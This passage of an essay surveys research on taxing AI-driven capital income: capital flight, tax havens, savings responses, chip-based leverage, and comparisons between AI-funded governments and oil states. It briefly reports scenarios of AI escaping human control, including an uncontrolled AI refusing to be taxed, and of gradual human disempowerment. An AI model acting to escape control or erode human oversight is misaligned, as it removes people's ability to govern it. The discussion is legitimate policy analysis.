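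*How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) also leaves out international financial flows. In its most disruptive scenario, the number of workers falls by 6 per cent and all the extra income from AI goes to capital owners in the richest fifth of the population. Taxing that income may be harder than in a closed economy if its owners can invest abroad.

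In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, Weinzierl (2025) raises a more basic problem with Korinek and Lockwood's tax, asking why an AI that people no longer control would let anyone tax it. He is less worried if people remain in charge, because most countries already tax dividends, capital gains and company profits, and these taxes help people accept the economic system as legitimate.

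Korinek and Lockwood say a surprise tax on existing capital would do less economic damage than a continuing tax on its normal return. They don't recommend the surprise tax, because it resembles expropriation and a government can't credibly promise to impose it only once. They suggest that governments could buy shares in AI companies instead. A government that owned a fifth of a company would be entitled to a fifth of its dividends even if the company moved every server abroad. Shares are therefore unusually good protection against capital flight, but the government has to buy them before they become too expensive, and a company can choose not to pay dividends.

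### Could AI capital escape?

Trammell and Patel think automation will make capital harder to tax in any one country, because factories would no longer need to be near skilled workers and could go almost anywhere. They also expect the largest fortunes to grow faster than everyone else's once AI can replace all labour, and they see a high, progressive tax on capital as essentially the only way to stop this.

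Faster growth would also let owners shift their wealth between countries more quickly by investing their profits elsewhere. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, and one raises its tax. He leaves his existing capital where it is but puts all his earnings into the other country. If capital earns 5 per cent a year, after about a decade he will have twice as much in the other country as in the one that raised its tax. If it earns 100 per cent, this takes less than a year.

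Trammell and Patel therefore want countries to tax capital together, but they expect this to get harder. Tax havens are small today, and larger countries can punish them easily. The United States got foreign banks to report their American customers by threatening a 30 per cent tax on American payments to them. But a haven full of robot factories might outgrow the countries trying to punish it. Trammell and Patel hope mainly that AI will make it easier to catch cheats and make binding promises.

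Zvi thinks the major powers could tax capital if they wanted to, because they could impose capital controls and force weaker countries to cooperate. He doubts voters would still control those powers once voters had lost their economic and military importance. He is much less confident about taxes within one country and says wealth taxes make rich people flee with their capital. The Scandinavian evidence only partly supports this, since the response was large in Norway but small in Sweden and Denmark.

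The economist Brian Albrecht points out in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) that stopping capital flight would not stop owners from avoiding a capital tax, because they can consume their money instead of investing it. Suppose savers will invest only if they earn 4 per cent after tax. With a 20 per cent tax on the return, an investment has to earn 5 per cent before tax, so nobody makes investments that would earn 4.5 per cent. Wages then fall just as they do when capital leaves, even if every country charges the same tax.

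This argument is strongest while people still earn wages. If wages had already fallen to almost nothing, the main cost of the tax would be slower growth, which Korinek and Lockwood include in their model. They also assume that an AI system that owns wealth reinvests the same share of its after-tax resources whatever the tax rate, while Albrecht's savers stop investing when the return is too low. Nobody knows which better describes how such AI systems would behave, and the answer could depend on the goals people give them.

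The global minimum tax shows that governments can cooperate on taxing capital, but also that a powerful country can win exceptions. AI may be easier to tax than ordinary company profits as long as a few countries control the supply of advanced chips. Those countries could refuse to supply chips to a tax haven, which would keep it from growing large in the way Trammell and Patel fear. But the same countries are home to the biggest AI companies and might prefer to protect them.

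### Governments that live on AI

A government that succeeds in taxing AI may no longer need much from its people. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares such a government to states that live on oil or minerals and neglect their citizens. Drago and Laine argue that governments and companies invest in people partly because they need their work, and would have less reason to do so if AI could replace it. They want developers to build AI that makes people more productive and to spread control of it widely, so that governments still need their citizens.

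Some evidence supports the comparison with oil. Andersen and Ross found that oil made transitions to democracy less likely after governments took most of the profits. By that reasoning, AI income would be most dangerous to democracy where the government collects it directly. But Dunning's work on Venezuela suggests that oil income can also help democracy by making the rich less afraid of elections.

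Norway was a democracy long before it found oil in 1969, and it has saved much of the proceeds in a public fund. This suggests strong institutions can survive a resource boom, though Norway still collects a lot of tax from its workers. Qatar relies much more on oil and gas, and gives its citizens generous benefits but little say in government. A country that relied on AI for its revenue could similarly look after its people without letting them choose their rulers.

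*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments serve people partly because they need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI took over all these roles, governments could slowly stop serving human interests, even without a coup. A constitution might still require elections, but leaders would have less to fear from ignoring the results.

Trammell and Patel are more hopeful about democracy. They think redistribution should become politically easier as long as elections continue, because governments would no longer need to reward hard work and voters tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages. They also argue that people could keep some power because they could still cause damage, even if the economy no longer depended on them.

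In a comment on their essay, Kulveit replied that a biological weapon threatens people much more than a government that runs on machines. He added that if ordinary people did have that kind of power, a government would have a reason to want fewer of them.
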